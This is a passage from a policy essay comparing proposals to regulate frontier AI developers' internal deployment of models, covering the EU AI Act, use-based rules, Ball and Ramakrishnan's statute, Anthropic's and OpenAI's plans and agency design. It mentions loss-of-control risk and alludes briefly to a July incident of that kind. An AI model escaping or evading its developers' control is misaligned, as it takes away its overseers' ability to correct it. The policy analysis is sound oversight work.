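Some scholars accept that unsold models are dangerous but see no need for a new regime. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that extending existing law "need not require regulatory reinvention." If a developer must test and secure a system before offering it to outsiders, the same duties should apply when it uses a comparable system internally. On Pistillo's reading, the EU's AI Act would do this without amendment.

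The duties would be substantial. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Pistillo notes that if the Act covers internal models, companies that have signed the Code will have to test those models for the ability to automate AI research.

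This approach is quick and uses existing regulators, but its weakness is that it compares internal systems with external ones. A developer that has never offered anything to outsiders has no external duties to extend, and its most unusual internal system may have no comparable product. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. A law can do that more clearly by naming those uses directly than by treating them as hypothetical sales.

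### Regulating uses instead of models

Other critics think that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI. Dean Ball took this view in 2024, warning in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that the political system would eventually abuse any law on models, however well written. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a system's actual behaviour matters more than its abilities, and that duties should increase with its impact, autonomy and exposure. It also recommends legal protection for companies that disclose incidents in good faith, which could make reporting more honest under any of these designs.

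The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to use waivers and pilot programmes to let AI into regulated industries while they gather data. It cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a success. That law also supports the argument for separate regimes. For years, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating rockets to protect the people on board, except after an accident or a close call. The agency could still protect people on the ground, who, unlike passengers, could not choose to accept the risk.

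Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than they look. A bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025 would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small firm might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Colorado passed a law of this type in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on disclosure and human review, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026).

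Use-based rules could cover internal deployment, since research with a model is a use of it, but their supporters rely on existing regulators for each industry, and AI laboratories don't have one. Some dangers also arise during training, before anyone has used the model, and the eventual users can't detect them. Even Lorica, who prefers sector rules, favours giving independent evaluators access to internal models and making laboratories report serious incidents involving them, so the use-based approach is probably incomplete.

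### Regulating the developer

Ball has since moved away from a purely use-based view. Ball (2025) proposed that developers could choose to be certified by government-authorised private bodies, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Only a company with customers would benefit from that protection, so a laboratory that used its models only in-house would have little reason to join.

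Ball's later proposal with Ramakrishnan avoids this problem. Their sample statute covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This threshold is a hazard trigger because it ignores sales. Because it counts planned spending, it also avoids the delay of a test based on last year's revenue.

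Proponents of separate regimes compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank or an AI company can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug company can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. Suppose an AI company has one model that is skilled at working autonomously but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker model that knows a great deal about them. A regulator that assessed each model separately might approve both and miss the danger of running them together. Other failures involve no model at all, such as letting a foreign government steal a training method.

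Regulating the developer also removes the need to define a "new" model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they find in anything they are "training, storing, or deploying", and report major decisions between those reports. This covers internal models from the start.

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the worry that companies will divide their spending among subsidiaries by noting that courts and regulators in banking and labour law already disregard such arrangements. With so few companies involved, evasion would be obvious. A larger gap in the $1 billion spending threshold is that a training run of 10^26 operations costs only about $56 million in chip rental, so a laboratory that borrowed other people's methods could train such a model and stay far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid in which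 training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole organisation under the rules, and call it "well worth considering." The hybrid would be a better trigger than either test alone if it left out the states' revenue condition.

### Testing models like aircraft

Two leading developers published plans for federal law in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wants an agency like the FAA to test and audit models, and to block or reverse the release of those that fail. Outside testers would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei says stricter measures may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

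Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The alternative spending test improves on the state laws because it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers.

The framework covers internal deployment only in part. Every six months, developers would report on the models they offer to outsiders and on "any substantially riskier models" that they deploy internally. Their security programme would have to protect the whole development environment, and an outside evaluator would get access to their most capable models. But developers would have to provide a detailed account of a particular model only when they offer it for general access, and they would decide for themselves whether an internal model was substantially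 riskier. Anthropic also copies the states' injury condition for incidents involving loss of control, so the July break-in would probably not have been reportable.

It is unclear whether the agency could stop internal use. The remedies include fines and bans on deploying further models. Anthropic elsewhere writes of models that a company "deploys internally," so an agency could argue that a ban on deployment covers those models. Amodei writes in one place of blocking a model's release and in another of blocking its deployment, so his wording doesn't settle the question.

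A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model's release or use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would bar any other part of the government from suspending "development, deployment, or internal use." The drafters therefore had internal use in mind, at least as something to protect from other agencies. The clause may be a response to June, when the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

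OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" and argues that the deadline rule allows release exactly when the evaluator is too busy to check. A short extension would be a safer default.

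OpenAI's plan covers internal models in two places. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers above a capability threshold, and their early priorities would include "highly capable internal deployments." Developers would also have to protect unreleased weights. But the duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models", so whether it covers a research prototype would be open to dispute.

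| Proposal | What applies to internal models | What waits for release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistillo's reading of the AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, once someone in the EU uses them | Detailed model report, as the Code now stands | The Commission can restrict a model in the EU |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Everything | Nothing | Left open |
| Anthropic's framework | Six-monthly reports on riskier models; security; outside evaluation | System card | Yes for release; unclear for internal use |
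| OpenAI's blueprint | Periodic outside assessment; security of weights | Government evaluation | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Quarterly reports; audits or outside verification | Report on each model | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |

Neither company's plan copies the part of aviation law that would have mattered most in July, the rules on testing aircraft before they are sold. A prototype needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before its first flight, and flight tests must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with little air traffic. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that developers may test dangerous abilities only on computers with no route to the internet. OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet, and Lorica considers this kind of security the least controversial of the proposals.

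### One agency or two

The American precedents favour separate agencies, though not overwhelmingly. Congress moved safety rulemaking from the Civil Aeronautics Board to the FAA in 1958 and could later close the board without disrupting the FAA. The Interstate Commerce Commission lost its authority over truck safety in the 1960s and was abolished three decades later, while the safety rules continued. Legislators seem to change their minds about economic controls more often than about safety, and it is easier to abolish an agency than to remove half of its functions. If a future Congress regretted its rules on access to cloud computing, it should be able to repeal them without reopening the rules on dangerous models.

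Separation has not guaranteed good safety regulation. The FAA did not regulate fares when it let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019, killing 346 people in total. *Radical Optionality* describes the opposite criticism of nuclear regulation, that excessive rules kept nuclear power expensive and that hundreds of thousands of people died early from air pollution it could have prevented. An agency whose only job is to prevent reactor accidents has little reason to consider those deaths. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. A safety agency for AI would need a similar instruction from the beginning, because models can also help people find new drugs and repair insecure software.

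A single agency would have one real advantage: it could pool the few people who know how to evaluate advanced models. But Khan worries that CAISI would have to set standards, test models, certify assessors and invent new measurements all at once, with the same few experts. That shortage is a reason not to give it competition cases as well. Those cases need economists and lawyers, whom the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission already employ.

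The choice of department may matter more than the number of agencies. Both the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint put safety oversight in the Commerce Department, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators also plan to give the commerce secretary the power to send in auditors. But the department's main job is to help American business grow, which creates a conflict close to the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Department, which Hawley and Blumenthal prefer, knows more about dangerous technology, but it runs laboratories that use AI, so it would be inspecting its own work. An independent commission would avoid both conflicts but take longer to set up.

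The EU instead has one institution, the European Commission, enforce the AI Act's rules on models, the Digital Markets Act and competition law. The Commission therefore weighed access against security itself when it ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants. In the United States, one agency might order a company to share a model while another forbids it. Congress could prevent this by giving the safety agency the final decision on whether sharing is dangerous. The competition authority would still need the right to see the evidence, so that a dominant company couldn't use safety as an excuse not to share.
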